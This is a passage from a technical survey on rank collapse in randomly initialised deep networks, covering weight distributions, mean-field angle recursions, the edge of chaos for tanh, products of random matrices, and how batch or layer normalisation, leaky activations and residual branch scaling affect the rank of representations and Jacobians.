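The third case follows from the count of closed walks above. The quadratic contributions were negligible there because they were of order 1/d², but with d² inputs there are enough of them to matter. In all three cases the outlier requires a nonzero quadratic coefficient a₂. For tanh a₂ = 0, so it never produces such an outlier, whatever the other quantities are. The linear-plus-noise model therefore describes the bulk correctly in the proportional regime but does not reliably predict whether a random layer makes a nonlinear pattern easy to read out.

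### Weights that are not Gaussian

The bulk is the same for many other weight distributions, because each entry of WX is a sum of many small, independent terms and is therefore close to Gaussian even when the weights are not. The theorem of Benigni and Péché requires independent weights with mean zero and light tails, meaning that very large values are extremely rare. A uniform distribution centered at zero meets these conditions.

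Gaussian and uniform weights, both common choices for initialisation, can give the same bulk but different largest singular values. In their later paper on the largest eigenvalues, Benigni and Péché show that the outliers created by the quadratic part depend on the kurtosis, the average fourth power of a weight divided by the square of its variance. The kurtosis is 3 for Gaussian weights and 1.8 for uniform ones. In the earlier example with σ(z) = (z² − 1)/√2 and input entries of 1 or −1, their formula predicts an outlier for Gaussian weights once √(mn) exceeds d, but for uniform weights only once it exceeds 2.5d.

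For fixed inputs, the weight distribution can affect even the bulk, because K depends on it. For example, if an input has only one nonzero coordinate, its product with each weight vector involves a single weight, so there is no averaging over weights.

The bulk also changes if the weights have heavy tails. *Global Law of Conjugate Kernel Random Matrices with Heavy-Tailed Weights* (Guionnet and Piccolo, 2025) studies two such cases in the proportional regime, with a smooth, bounded and odd activation function such as arctan. In the first, the weights follow a symmetric stable distribution, which resembles a Gaussian but has infinite variance. In the second, the weight matrix is sparse, and each neuron has only a few nonzero weights even as d grows. In both cases the eigenvalue distribution still converges, but to a different limit than with Gaussian weights.

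The argument that the entries of WX are Gaussian fails for heavy-tailed weights, because a few large weights dominate each neuron's sum. Two neurons whose large weights fall on the same input coordinate give strongly correlated outputs, even as the dimension grows. If the weights are sparse, with q nonzero weights per neuron on average, a neuron has none with probability about e^(−q), and an odd activation function then gives a row of zeros. For q = 0.5, about 61 per cent of the rows are zero, so the exact rank is at most about 0.39m.

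In simulations with 10,000 inputs, 10,000 dimensions and 6,500 neurons, Guionnet and Piccolo found that the eigenvalues were widely spread when the weights had very heavy tails and more concentrated as the weight distribution approached a Gaussian. All moments of the limiting eigenvalue distribution are finite because σ is bounded, but Guionnet and Piccolo conjecture that its support is unbounded, unlike that of the Marchenko-Pastur law. They study heavy-tailed weights because trained networks often have them. Their theorem assumes independent weights, but training makes weights depend on one another and on the data.

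## What happens to the representation when random layers are stacked?

In a deep network, the post-activation matrix of one layer is the input matrix of the next, so the single-layer results apply again at each layer. With ReLU, each layer brings every pair of representations slightly closer in direction, until nearly all the energy lies along one common direction. This drift is called rank collapse, and two short recursions describe it for very wide layers.

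Burkholz and Dubatovka (2018), in *Initialization of ReLUs for Dynamical Isometry*, proved that with Gaussian weights the distribution of a network's outputs depends on the inputs only through their inner products, even in narrow networks. It is therefore enough to follow the Gram matrix from layer to layer, which for two inputs means following two lengths and an angle.

### The length recursion and the variance rules

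Let every layer have m neurons and weights of variance A/m, and add to each weighted sum a random bias of variance B. Let q be the average squared weighted sum in a layer for one input. Given the layer below, each weighted sum is Gaussian, and its variance is A times the average squared output of that layer, plus B. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, replaced this average over neurons by its expected value, an approach known as mean-field theory. The length in the next layer is then

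q′ = A · E[σ(√q z)²] + B,

where z is a standard Gaussian number.

For ReLU the expected value is q/2, so without biases q′ = Aq/2, and the length stays constant if A = 2. This is He's rule, which gives the weights a variance of 2/m. For tanh and small q, σ(t) is close to t, so q′ is close to Aq and the right choice is A = 1. This is Glorot's rule for layers of equal width, which gives a variance of 1/m. *Optimal Initialization in Depth* (Kogler, Schwarz and Kittle, 2026) also gives He's rule for leaky ReLU with slope a on the negative side, where the variance is 2/((1 + a²)m).

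Glorot's rule does not keep the length quite constant, because tanh is only approximately linear. At A = 1 and B = 0, q decreases like 1/(2ℓ) after ℓ layers. For larger A, q settles at a nonzero value that is the same for every nonzero input, for example q = 1 at A = 2.54. In Poole and colleagues' experiments, q often settled within only four layers.

### The angle between two inputs under ReLU

The recursion for a pair of inputs works the same way, with the product of two responses in place of the square. Let c be the correlation between the weighted sums of the two inputs in a layer, and suppose that both lengths have settled at q. Then

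c′ = (A · E[σ(u)σ(u′)] + B) / q,

where u and u′ are Gaussian numbers with variance q and correlation c. Without biases, c′ is also the cosine of the angle between the layer's two outputs.

For ReLU without biases, the expected value is the arc-cosine kernel. If θ is the angle between two representations and θ′ is the angle one layer later,

cos θ′ = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / π.

The cosine between two perpendicular inputs rises from 0 to 0.318 after one layer, 0.494 after two, 0.605 after three and 0.681 after four, and it tends to 1. The increase follows from the Hermite series c′ = 1/π + c/2 + c²/(2π) + …, so each layer adds a new mean spike of 1/π and keeps about half of the existing correlation.

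Subtracting cos θ from both sides of the recursion gives

cos θ′ − cos θ = (sin θ − θ cos θ) / π.

The right-hand side is positive for every angle above zero, so each layer brings every pair closer together. But it is about θ³/(3π) for small angles, which makes the last part of the approach slow. Since cos θ is about 1 − θ²/2, the recursion becomes

θ′ ≈ θ − θ²/(3π), or equivalently 1/θ′ ≈ 1/θ + 1/(3π).

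The reciprocal of the angle thus grows by about 0.106 per layer. When the number of layers ℓ is large, the starting value 1/θ no longer matters and the angle is about 3π/ℓ. At 100 layers this gives 5.4 degrees, while iterating the exact recursion from 90 degrees gives 4.8. Two inputs that start 30 degrees apart end up 4.5 degrees apart, so a perpendicular pair and a fairly similar pair end up with almost the same angle.

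At each depth, all pairs of 100 perpendicular inputs have the same cosine c. The largest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix is proportional to 1 + 99c, and the other 99 to 1 − c.

| ReLU layers | Angle between any two | Stable rank | Participation ratio | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71° | 3.08 | 9.1 | 93 |
| 2 | 60° | 2.00 | 4.0 | 88 |
| 3 | 53° | 1.64 | 2.7 | 84 |
| 10 | 29° | 1.15 | 1.3 | 63 |
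| 100 | 4.8° | 1.004 | 1.007 | 10.7 |

The exact rank is 100 in every row. Measured by the stable rank, the collapse is nearly complete after ten layers. The effective rank falls much more slowly, because even at 100 layers the other 99 singular values, all equal and each about 170 times smaller than the largest, together make up more than a third of the sum.

### Weight scale, biases and the two phases of tanh

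The angle recursion for ReLU does not contain A, so the weight scale changes only the lengths, as in a single layer. PyTorch's default corresponds to A = 1/3, as Caesar (2026) notes in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*. In a ReLU network without biases, this default divides the squared length by six in each layer, or by about 60 million over ten layers, but the table above does not change.

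Biases change this because they add the same constant B to every entry of the covariance matrix of the weighted sums. This rank-one term makes the representations of all inputs more alike. With A = 1 and any positive B, the squared length settles at 2B and 1 − c eventually halves with each layer, so the collapse is exponential. *On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training* (2019) identifies A = 2 and B = 0 as the single critical point for ReLU, where the correlation still tends to 1, but more slowly than exponentially.

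For tanh, the weight scale also changes the angles, because A determines q and therefore how nonlinear each layer is. Without biases, the Hermite series of tanh has only odd powers, so c′ is smaller than c for every c between 0 and 1, and each layer moves such a pair of inputs closer to perpendicular. A small cosine shrinks by 7 per cent per layer at A = 2.54 and by about 0.1 per cent at A = 1.1. At the larger scale, twenty wide tanh layers raise the stable rank of 100 inputs at 60 degrees to one another from 1.98 to about 7. Below A = 1, all lengths shrink towards zero and the network is nearly linear, so the angles hardly change.

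With biases, the weights push inputs apart and the biases pull them together. Poole and colleagues decide which effect wins for similar inputs by the slope of the correlation recursion at c = 1,

χ₁ = A · E[σ′(√q z)²],

where σ′ is the derivative of σ and q is the settled length. If χ₁ is below 1, small differences shrink in every layer and all inputs converge to the same representation. This is the ordered phase. If χ₁ is above 1, small differences grow and c settles below 1, in what is called the chaotic phase. The boundary, χ₁ = 1, is the edge of chaos. With a bias variance of 0.09 it lies at A = 1.95 for tanh.

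Poole and colleagues illustrate the phases by sending a circle of inputs through random tanh networks with 1,000 neurons per layer. By layers 5 and 10, the circle was more tangled with large weights than with small ones, and its singular values were more even. Chaos thus spreads the representations over more directions by separating inputs that were almost identical. Correlations between inputs typically took about 20 layers to approach their final value, much longer than the lengths of the activation vectors did.

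Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) calculated how fast c converges in *Deep Information Propagation*. Away from the edge, the distance between c and its final value shrinks like e^(−ℓ/ξ) with depth ℓ. In the ordered phase, ξ = −1/ln χ₁, which is about 9 layers for χ₁ = 0.9 and 99 layers for χ₁ = 0.99. At the edge, ξ is infinite.

Even on the edge of chaos, the correlation c between two inputs converges to 1 with depth. For smooth activation functions, 1 − c falls like 1/ℓ, while for ReLU it falls like 1/ℓ² because the angle falls like 1/ℓ. The constant can also make convergence much slower for smooth activations. For tanh at A = 1.24 with a bias variance of 0.002, a point on the edge, the recursion takes two perpendicular inputs to a cosine of about 0.6 after 96 layers, compared with three layers for ReLU.

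ReLU networks without biases have no chaotic phase if chaotic means that the angle between two inputs grows with depth. For A above 2, χ₁ = A/2 is greater than 1 and the distance between two inputs grows, but their lengths grow at least as fast, and the angle between them still shrinks.

### Deep linear networks collapse for a different reason

If σ is the identity and there are no biases, the correlation recursion is c′ = c, so in the infinite-width limit the angles between activations stay the same at every depth. A linear network of fixed width still collapses if it is deep enough, because the ratios between the singular values of a product of random matrices grow as more matrices are multiplied.

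The post-activation matrix of such a network is PX, where P = W_L … W₁ is the product of the weight matrices. Each singular value of P grows or shrinks exponentially with depth, at a rate known as a Lyapunov exponent. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Rank Diminishing in Deep Neural Networks*, give the ratios for independent Gaussian matrices. For large width m, the k-th singular value relative to the largest behaves approximately like

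((m − k + 1)/m)^(L/2).

With 100 neurons per layer, the 51st singular value is thus about a thousandth of the largest after 20 layers. The second singular value shrinks much more slowly relative to the largest. Their ratio is about e^(−L/(2m)), which is still 0.6 after 100 layers and reaches 0.08 after 500. The logarithms of the singular values also vary randomly between networks, by an amount that grows like √L according to *Recent exact and asymptotic results for products of independent random matrices* (2015), so the top two are reliably far apart only when the depth is well above the width.

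*Non-asymptotic Results for Singular Values of Gaussian Matrix Products* (2020) proves that when depth L and width m both grow and the weights have variance 1/m, the squared singular values of the product of the weight matrices, raised to the power 1/L, are spread uniformly between 0 and 1. About half of the squared singular values are therefore below 2^(−L). A few can be very large, and *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) also describes this long tail.

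Once a single singular value dominates in a linear network, each representation is approximately a positive or negative multiple of one fixed vector. Two perpendicular inputs therefore end up parallel or opposite with equal probability, whereas ReLU always makes them parallel. Random orthogonal weight matrices, whose singular values are all equal, remove the collapse completely in linear networks, but with ReLU they leave the mean spike in place, so in wide layers the angles still decay like 3π/ℓ.

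Skip connections alone do not prevent the linear kind either. Daneshmand, Kohler and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Understanding of Batch-Normalization*, considered layers that add a fixed multiple of the random matrix to the identity. They proved that, along some sequence of depths, the rescaled output converges to a matrix of rank one. In their simulations with 32 neurons per layer, both linear and tanh networks reached a numerical rank of one. (The next section discusses normalisation and smaller branches, which do help.)

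### Fluctuations that add up with depth

Hanin's theorem that wide random networks have Gaussian outputs keeps the number of layers fixed. The recursions also assume that each layer's average over neurons equals its expected value. But a ReLU layer of m neurons under He's rule multiplies the squared length of a representation by a random factor with mean 1 and variance 5/m. The factors are independent from layer to layer, and their logarithms add up.

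*The Neural Covariance SDE* (Li, Nica and Roy, 2022) derives the limit in which depth L and width m grow together. In this limit, the logarithm of the ratio of the squared length to its starting value is Gaussian with mean −5L/(2m) and variance 5L/m. The median squared length is therefore 0.78 times the original after 100 layers of 1,000 neurons, and 0.08 times after 100 layers of 100 neurons. In the second case, about a third of networks differ from the median by more than a factor of nine. If the widths vary, the sum of 1/m over the layers replaces L/m, so a single layer of 10 neurons adds about as much variance as 100 layers of 1,000.

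Burkholz and Dubatovka show that He's rule preserves the average squared length of the representation over random networks of any width. However, a few networks with very long representations keep this average up, and in a typical network the representation shrinks with depth. For leaky ReLU, Kogler and colleagues prove that the logarithm of the length changes at a constant rate per layer in the long run. At width 2 and slope 0.1, this rate is −0.82 under He's rule, so the length shrinks by more than half per layer on average.

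Plain ReLU has no such constant rate. For a given input, all m neurons of a layer output zero with probability 2^(−m), and without biases every later layer then outputs zeros too. With 10 neurons in each layer, this happens about once per thousand layers, and with 100 neurons it practically never happens.

The angle between two inputs also shrinks faster at finite width. Jakub and Nica (2023), in *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, calculated the average change in ln sin²θ from one ReLU layer to the next. Halving their formula gives, for small angles and large widths,

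ln θ′ ≈ ln θ − θ/(3π) − 1/m.

The second term on the right is the infinite-width effect. Once the angle is close to 3π/ℓ, this term is about 1/ℓ, so the finite-width term becomes larger when the depth reaches the width. The angle then decays exponentially. With 100 neurons per layer and perpendicular inputs, the typical angle is about 2.7 degrees after 100 layers and 0.26 degrees after 300. At infinite width, the corresponding angles are 4.8 and 1.7 degrees.

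The extra term can be explained by the product of random matrices. Two nearly parallel inputs activate almost the same neurons, about half of them, so the layer acts on the pair like a linear layer of width m/2. In a linear network of width m, the angle shrinks by a factor of about e^(−1/(2m)) per layer, so at width m/2 the factor is about e^(−1/m). A ReLU network therefore has both kinds of collapse, and the ratio of depth to width determines which one dominates.

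Jakub and Nica also calculated how much the angle θ varies between networks. The variance of ln sin²θ grows by about 8/m per layer, so after as many layers as there are neurons per layer, the angle in an individual network typically differs from the median by a factor of about four. For 5,000 simulated networks of width 256 and a starting angle of 0.1 radians, a statistical test could not distinguish the distribution of angles after 30 layers from the predicted one. Li and colleagues point out that the noise vanishes as the cosine approaches 1, so a pair that comes close together by chance tends to stay close.

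The edge of chaos for tanh also moves at finite width. Caesar calculated that at a bias variance of 0.05, the value of A at which the typical distance between two similar inputs stays constant is about 8/m higher than in mean-field theory. In simulations at width 64, the difference was 0.14. A network of that width initialised on the mean-field edge is therefore in the ordered phase, and it shrinks the squared distance by a factor of 14 over 100 layers. The average over many networks has its critical point at an A slightly below the mean-field value. This explains why calculations of averages had found no shift of order 1/m, while simulations of single networks had found one.

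Caesar also sent 128 pairs of inputs of varying similarity through the same random network and estimated how much information about their original similarity survived. ReLU networks under He's rule transmitted 1.3 to 4.6 times fewer bits than tanh networks on the edge of chaos.

### Exact rank and the rank of the Jacobian

Feng and colleagues also prove that the Jacobian's rank can never increase with depth, but their theorem does not cover the post-activation matrix. The Jacobian contains the derivatives of a layer's outputs with respect to the coordinates of one input, so its rank is the number of independent directions in which the output can move when that input changes slightly.

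By the chain rule, the Jacobian of a network is the product of the Jacobians of its layers, and the rank of a product is at most the rank of each factor. If one layer loses a direction, no later layer can recover it. Feng and colleagues define the rank of a network as the largest rank of its Jacobian over all inputs. They prove that neither this rank nor the dimension of the surface on which the representations lie can increase with depth.

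The exact rank of Y can increase, because it counts the dimensions of the smallest flat space through the origin that contains the representations, and a curved surface can span many more dimensions than its own. For example, if 100 inputs lie on a straight line that misses the origin, X has rank 2. A single layer of 100 tanh neurons bends the line into a curve, and with probability one the layer's post-activation matrix has rank 100. The curve is still one-dimensional, as the theorem requires, and stays so at every depth.

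If a layer in the middle of a network has 10 neurons, its post-activation matrix for 1,000 inputs has rank at most 10. A wide tanh layer above it generally restores the rank to 1,000, but the Jacobian's rank stays at 10 or below in all later layers. In ReLU networks, the Jacobian at a typical input loses rank from the first layer on, because about half the neurons are inactive and their rows are zero.

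## Which design choices keep representations from collapsing?

Ten plain ReLU layers bring the stable rank of 100 perpendicular inputs down to 1.15. Orthogonal weights, normalisation, skip connections and wider hidden layers all counteract this kind of loss. Some preserve the rank of the representation, the matrix with one column per input, while others preserve the rank of the input-output Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the network's output with respect to one input. During training, the gradient passes through the transpose of this Jacobian to reach the lower layers, so it arrives along few directions if the Jacobian has few large singular values.

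Representations can collapse even when all singular values of the network's Jacobian are 1. This happens when the activation function is the absolute value and the weight matrices are orthogonal. Every neuron's derivative is 1 or −1, so each layer's Jacobian is its weight matrix with the signs of some rows flipped, which is still orthogonal. The singular values therefore stay at 1 at any depth. Yet in a wide network the cosine between two perpendicular inputs rises to 0.64 after one layer, 0.77 after two and 0.84 after three. Each layer acts like a fold in a sheet of paper, where every small patch keeps its shape but distant points land close together. The Jacobian can also lose rank when the representation does not. For example, a wide tanh layer above a narrow one restores the rank of the representation but not that of the Jacobian.

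### Orthogonal weights and dynamical isometry

The Jacobian of a plain network with L layers is the product

D_L W_L … D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁,

where each D is a diagonal matrix that holds the derivatives of the activation function at that layer's neurons. If all singular values of this product stay close to 1, the network has dynamical isometry. Small changes to the input then keep their size in every direction, and so do gradients on the way back.

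Gaussian weights rule out isometry in a deep network of fixed width because the singular values of their product spread further apart with depth. Random orthogonal weights avoid this, but the entries of D, which are the activation function's slopes, must also all have nearly the same magnitude. According to Everett's summary of the literature, this leaves only two kinds of activation function. Nearly linear functions come close to isometry but add little expressive power. Functions that resemble the absolute value achieve isometry exactly but make the representations of different inputs more similar.

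ReLU fails because its derivative is 0 for half of the neurons. With orthogonal weights scaled by √2, which keeps the average length constant, half of one layer's singular values are √2 and half are 0. The next layer keeps an unrelated set of directions, so after two wide layers the nonzero singular values are spread between 0 and 2. Changing the weight scale multiplies every singular value by the same number, so the zeros stay 0.

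### Activation functions that are almost linear

Leaky ReLU with slope a on the negative side shows what one gains by moving towards a linear function. It is the sum of two parts, (1 + a)/2 times the identity and (1 − a)/2 times the absolute value. On Gaussian inputs the two parts are uncorrelated, so their kernels add. The identity leaves the cosine between two representations unchanged, and only the absolute value raises it. Working this out for a wide layer, the increase in the cosine is ReLU's increase multiplied by

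(1 − a)² / (1 + a²).

A leaky ReLU with negative slope a raises the cosine between two inputs by (1 − a)²/(1 + a²) times as much per layer as a ReLU does from the same starting cosine. This factor is 0.98 for the common choice a = 0.01, which hardly helps. It falls to 0.2 at a = 0.5 and 0.01 at a = 0.87, so 100 layers with slope 0.87 raise the cosine about as much as one ReLU layer. Two perpendicular inputs end up about 75 degrees apart after those 100 layers, compared with 4.8 degrees after 100 ReLU layers. To keep the final angle the same at any depth L, 1 − a has to shrink like 1/√L.

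The drawback is that each layer is nearly linear. At slope 0.87, the absolute-value part holds only 0.5 per cent of a layer's energy. Shaping the activation function also removes only the collapse that exists at infinite width. With Gaussian weights, the singular values still drift apart once the depth is comparable to the width, as they do in linear networks. Li and colleagues let depth and width grow together, and obtain a useful limit for the angles by letting both slopes of the activation function approach 1 at a rate of 1/√m.

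### What the batch normalisation theorems prove

Batch normalisation rescales each neuron's responses to a batch of inputs, usually after subtracting their average. In matrix terms, it gives every row the same length. Daneshmand, Kohler and colleagues, in *Batch Normalization Provably Avoids Rank Collapse for Randomly Initialised Deep Networks* (2020), analysed linear layers of m neurons with m inputs, a skip connection and no mean subtraction. (This is the published version of the paper that proved the collapse of unnormalised linear networks with skip connections.)

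Exact rank is of little use here because a square Gaussian matrix is invertible with probability one. In exact arithmetic, a linear network of constant width therefore keeps its full rank at every finite depth, with or without normalisation. The theorem instead concerns the number of singular values whose square is at least τ times the average square. Averaged over infinitely many layers, this number is at least of order (1 − τ)²√m.

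Part of the proof shows by contradiction that the rank cannot fall to one. In the m by m table of correlations between the neurons' responses, normalisation fixes the diagonal at 1. If the representation had rank one, every other entry would be 1 or −1. When the branch is small enough, no single layer could change an entry's sign, so each entry would keep its value at every later layer. But the weight distribution is symmetric around zero, so each off-diagonal entry must average zero over depth, which is impossible if it stays at 1 or −1.

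To get from there to √m, Daneshmand and colleagues use a quantity equal to the participation ratio. In the long run, the expected sum of squared eigenvalues of the correlation table must stay the same from layer to layer. Expanding the effect of one layer for a small branch bounds the sum of the cubed eigenvalues, which gives an average participation ratio of at least √((1 − κ)m). They prove that the constant κ is below 1 and estimate by simulation that it is below 0.9. For 1,000 neurons and κ = 0.9, the average participation ratio is at least 10.

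The conditions matter as much as the bound:

- The input matrix has full rank, the branch is sufficiently small, and the long-run distribution of the representations is unique.
- The formal theorem requires weights with bounded support, so it covers the uniform distribution but not, strictly, the Gaussian.
- The bound has order √m only if κ does not approach 1 as the width grows, which is an assumption.
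- Extending the bound from the average over depth to each single layer needs the further assumption that the count never rises with depth. That sits badly with their own simulation, in which normalisation quickly amplified the small singular values of nearly collinear inputs.

The paper's experiments go further than its theorem. For widths m from 8 to 256, the average count over a million layers followed √m even without skip connections. With 32 neurons and up to 50,000 layers, normalised linear and ReLU networks both kept a numerical rank above √32, or about 5.7, while unnormalised ones collapsed. The ReLU result comes only from simulation, and the paper lists a proof as an open question.

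A later paper overstates this result. *Batch Normalization Orthogonalizes Representations in Deep Random Networks* (Daneshmand, Joudaki and Bach, 2021) assumes that the smallest singular value of the representation stays above a constant s in every layer. At one point it states that the 2020 paper had shown this for widths of at least order n², where n is the number of inputs. The 2020 paper reports only an observation that the representations keep full rank, which is weaker than a fixed lower bound on the smallest singular value.

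Under this assumption, Daneshmand, Joudaki and Bach prove that linear layers with Gaussian weights and batch normalisation make the representations of different inputs nearly perpendicular. They measure the distance from this ideal by the orthogonality gap, which in the terms used here equals √(1/PR − 1/n), with PR the participation ratio. Its expected value after ℓ + 1 layers is at most

2(1 − 2s/3)^ℓ + 3n/(s√m).

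The matrix is scaled so that its squared singular values sum to 1, so s can be at most 1/√n. The last term is then at least 3n^(3/2)/√m. Since the gap is always below 1, the bound is uninformative unless m exceeds 9n³, which is 9,000 neurons for 10 inputs and 9 million for 100. Networks did much better than the bound guarantees in simulations. The gap fell exponentially for about 20 layers and then fluctuated around a small value, which shrank with width like m^(−0.46), close to the predicted power of −1/2.

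Normalisation also makes the mean-field recursions more reliable. *On Bridging the Gap between Mean Field and Finite Width* (2022) studies how the error of the infinite-width prediction for the Gram matrix spreads through the layers of a batch-normalised network, and its 2023 successor reports that batch normalisation keeps this error from growing with depth.

### Centring after the activation function

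Layer normalisation works on the columns instead of the rows. For each input, it subtracts the average over the neurons and rescales the result to a fixed length. Joudaki, Daneshmand and Bach (2023) analyse it in *On the impact of activation and normalization in obtaining isometric embeddings* using a measure they call isometry, the geometric mean of the Gram matrix's eigenvalues divided by their arithmetic mean. Isometry is 1 if all eigenvalues are equal and 0 if any is zero.

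Rescaling all columns to the same length provably never lowers the isometry, and raises it if the lengths differ. The proof uses only the determinant and holds for any weights, trained or not. The result does not carry over to the other measures of spread. For example, suppose 98 of 100 inputs have very short, almost identical representations, and the other two are long and perpendicular to everything else. The participation ratio is about 2. Rescaling lowers it to 1.04, because the 98 similar columns then dominate.

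As in a single layer, rescaling leaves the mean spike in place, and subtracting the mean after the activation function removes it. For a very wide network that subtracts the mean and rescales in every layer, the constant term disappears from the Hermite series, and the cosine c between two representations becomes, for ReLU,

c′ = 0.73c + 0.23c² + 0.02c⁴ + …

Perpendicular inputs now stay perpendicular, and two inputs at 60 degrees reach a cosine of about 0.05 after ten layers. Joudaki and colleagues prove that the Gram matrix converges to the identity for every nonlinear activation function with a Hermite expansion, as long as the input Gram matrix has no zero eigenvalue. The negative logarithm of the isometry eventually shrinks with depth at least as fast as powers of 1/(2 − λ), where λ is the linear part's share of the energy after centring. The value of 2 − λ is (3π − 4)/(2π − 2), or 1.27,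 for ReLU, about 1.07 for tanh, and 1 for a linear network, where the isometry does not improve. This rate is conservative near the identity, where the series above shrinks the logarithm by a factor of 0.73², or 0.54, per ReLU layer, while the guaranteed factor is only 0.79.

An even spectrum does not guarantee a good representation. The same series shows that centring also pushes similar inputs apart. The squared distance between two nearly identical representations grows by a factor of 1.47 per layer. Centring thus moves ReLU networks into the chaotic phase that they otherwise lack, and at great depth the representations of any two distinct inputs are perpendicular, however similar the inputs were. The average squared singular value of the Jacobian also grows by a factor of 1.47 per layer, or about 200 million over 50 layers.

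In simulations, Joudaki and colleagues found that the Gram matrix can stay far from the identity if normalisation comes before the activation function. They also write that transformers use the favourable order, with normalisation after the activation function. That is doubtful for the standard transformer block, which has a second weight matrix between the activation function and the next normalisation. This matrix turns the shared direction away from the all-ones vector, so subtracting the average over the neurons no longer removes it.

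### Skip connections and the size of the branch

A skip connection carries a layer's input forward unchanged and adds the output of the layer, the branch. For a network of L such blocks, h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + β f(h_{ℓ−1}), where h is the vector that runs through the network (the residual stream), f is the branch and β its scale. The Jacobian is then

(I + βJ_L) … (I + βJ₂)(I + βJ₁),

with J_ℓ the Jacobian of the branch in block ℓ. Branches lose rank, but the identity has full rank, so each skip restores some of what the branch would lose. Everett made this visible in a network of 48 blocks by placing a skip around every fourth block only. The effective rank of the Jacobian fell through each group of blocks and jumped back up at each skip.

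In a residual network, how much of the rank survives depends on the branch-to-skip ratio, which is the size of the branch's Jacobian relative to the identity. Suppose a branch has M weight matrices, each scaled by g, and its output is scaled by β. With ReLU, the ratio is proportional to R = βg^M, because each matrix contributes one factor of g. Networks with the same R compute the same function at initialisation, so β and g affect the rank only through R.

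Depth enters through a counting argument. Multiplying out the product gives 2^L paths, each of which takes either the skip or the branch at every block. There are about L^k/k! paths that take k branches, and each has a relative size of about R^k. At initialisation the blocks' weights are independent, so the paths point in almost unrelated directions and their sum grows like the square root of their number. The total for k branches is

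(R√L)^k / √(k!),

which depends on R and L only through R√L. Everett confirmed this for widths of 256: the value of R that kept the effective rank at a given level fell with depth with a fitted exponent of −0.50. Scaling the branch by β = 1/√L therefore makes the Jacobian's rank at initialisation independent of depth. It also explains why skip connections did not save the unnormalised linear networks of Daneshmand and colleagues, whose branch scale was fixed. R√L then grows without limit.

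When branches are small, layers get little signal to build on one another. In a 48-block network with β = 1, the largest contribution to the Jacobian came from paths through only three branches, while with β = 1/√L it came from the path that skips every block. A network with β = 1/√L behaves like a collection of shallow networks whose outputs are added. At this extreme, even ReLU networks reach dynamical isometry. Many leading language models keep β = 1, which Everett takes as a sign that a stronger branch has benefits in practice.

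### Why normalising after the addition collapses the Jacobian

The original transformer normalised the residual stream after each addition (Post-Norm), while most current models normalise only the input of each branch (Pre-Norm). The Jacobian's rank differs greatly between the two because their branch-to-skip ratios differ.

Under Pre-Norm the stream itself is never rescaled. Each branch adds a vector of roughly constant length that is almost perpendicular to the stream, so with ReLU the squared length of the stream grows in proportion to 1 + R²ℓ/2. The branch sees a normalised input, which divides its Jacobian by the length of the stream. In block ℓ the ratio is therefore

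R / √(1 + R²(ℓ − 1)/2).

For R = 1, it falls from 1 to 0.14 by block 100. Later blocks are small perturbations of the identity and reduce the rank less and less.

Post-Norm resets the residual stream to the same length in every block, so the ratio stays at R and every block keeps removing rank. At 384 blocks, the sum of the branch Jacobians was 14 times as large as the identity under Post-Norm and 2.4 times as large under Pre-Norm. The effective rank fell to 1 or 2 per cent of the width in the worst Post-Norm networks, but stayed above 20 per cent with Pre-Norm across the same range of depths and weight scales. Effective rank also predicted which networks could learn to classify CIFAR-10 images, a result covered in the section on training.

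The rank collapses even when normalisation removes no direction from the Jacobian. Rescaling a vector to a fixed length normally removes the vector's own direction, and under Post-Norm every path passes through this step, so this loss was a rival explanation for the collapse. Everett tested it by treating the length as a constant when computing derivatives, which leaves the network's outputs unchanged but removes no direction. The resulting rank differed by at most 0.4 per cent of full rank. A network without normalisation also collapsed at the same rate. Its stream grows, but the Jacobian of a ReLU branch does not depend on the length of its input, so the ratio stays constant there too.

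The random-walk argument depends on independent weights. In the language models GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium, the Jacobians of different feed-forward branches were uncorrelated at initialisation, as the argument assumes. After training, their average correlation was 0.18 in Small and 0.15 in Medium, and their sum was about twice as large as the argument predicts. The stream also grew faster than at initialisation, which further shrinks the ratio in late blocks.

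### Mean spikes that line up across layers

Skip connections protect the Jacobian but can harm the representation. The residual stream is a running sum, so if every branch adds a vector in the same direction for all inputs, that direction eventually dominates. With an uncentred activation function, each branch output has a mean spike, and the harm depends on whether the spikes of successive layers point the same way.

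If the branch has one weight matrix, they do. ReLU's outputs go straight into the stream, and their average is positive in every coordinate, whatever the weights are. Once this shared component dominates, every normalised input to a branch is close to the all-ones vector. The weighted sums are then standard Gaussian numbers that depend on the layer's weights but hardly on the input. For two layers these numbers are independent, so the inner product of the two mean outputs is proportional to E[σ]² and their squared lengths to E[σ²]. The correlation is

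E[σ]² / E[σ²],

which is 1/π for ReLU, the same number that sets the one-layer spike. A sum of 512 vectors of equal length with this correlation is about 13 times as long as a sum of 512 uncorrelated ones.

A second weight matrix after the activation function rotates each layer's spike into its own random direction. The spikes don't cancel. They add up like a random walk, which grows only with the square root of the depth. Everett measured the effect in networks of width 256 with Pre-Norm and 512 blocks:

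| Branch | Correlation between two layers' mean outputs | Growth of the summed mean after ℓ blocks | Share of energy in the top direction at depth 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, one matrix | 0.320 | ℓ^0.99 | 1.00 |
| ReLU, two matrices | 0.002 | ℓ^0.56 | 0.70 |
| tanh | 0.000 | only sampling noise | 0.08 |

In the two-matrix network, the other 30 per cent of the energy spread over hundreds of directions, and the effective rank stayed near half the width. With one matrix, the effective rank fell to about 2.

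The figure of 0.70 follows from the angle recursion for plain ReLU layers. In a very wide two-matrix network with R = 1, the stream's squared length is 1 + ℓ/2 after ℓ blocks, and the newest block contributes 1/2 of that total's units. Each block therefore moves the cosine between two inputs by only 1/(ℓ + 2) of the step that a plain ReLU layer would take. The sum of these fractions grows logarithmically with depth and reaches about 5.3 after 512 blocks. If the inputs start perpendicular, their cosine reaches 0.70 by then, which for many inputs is also the share of energy in the top direction. The second matrix thus greatly slows the collapse without stopping it, so that 512 blocks collapse the representation about as far as four or five plain ReLU layers.

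Normalisation can stop the growth of the spike in a one-matrix network only if it acts on the branch's output and subtracts the mean. Everett compared the options at depth 512:

| Normalisation in a one-matrix ReLU network | Effective rank of the representation, as a share of width |
|---|---|
| Rescale the branch input | 0.009 |
| Subtract the mean from the branch input and rescale | 0.078 |
| Rescale the branch input and output | 0.008 |
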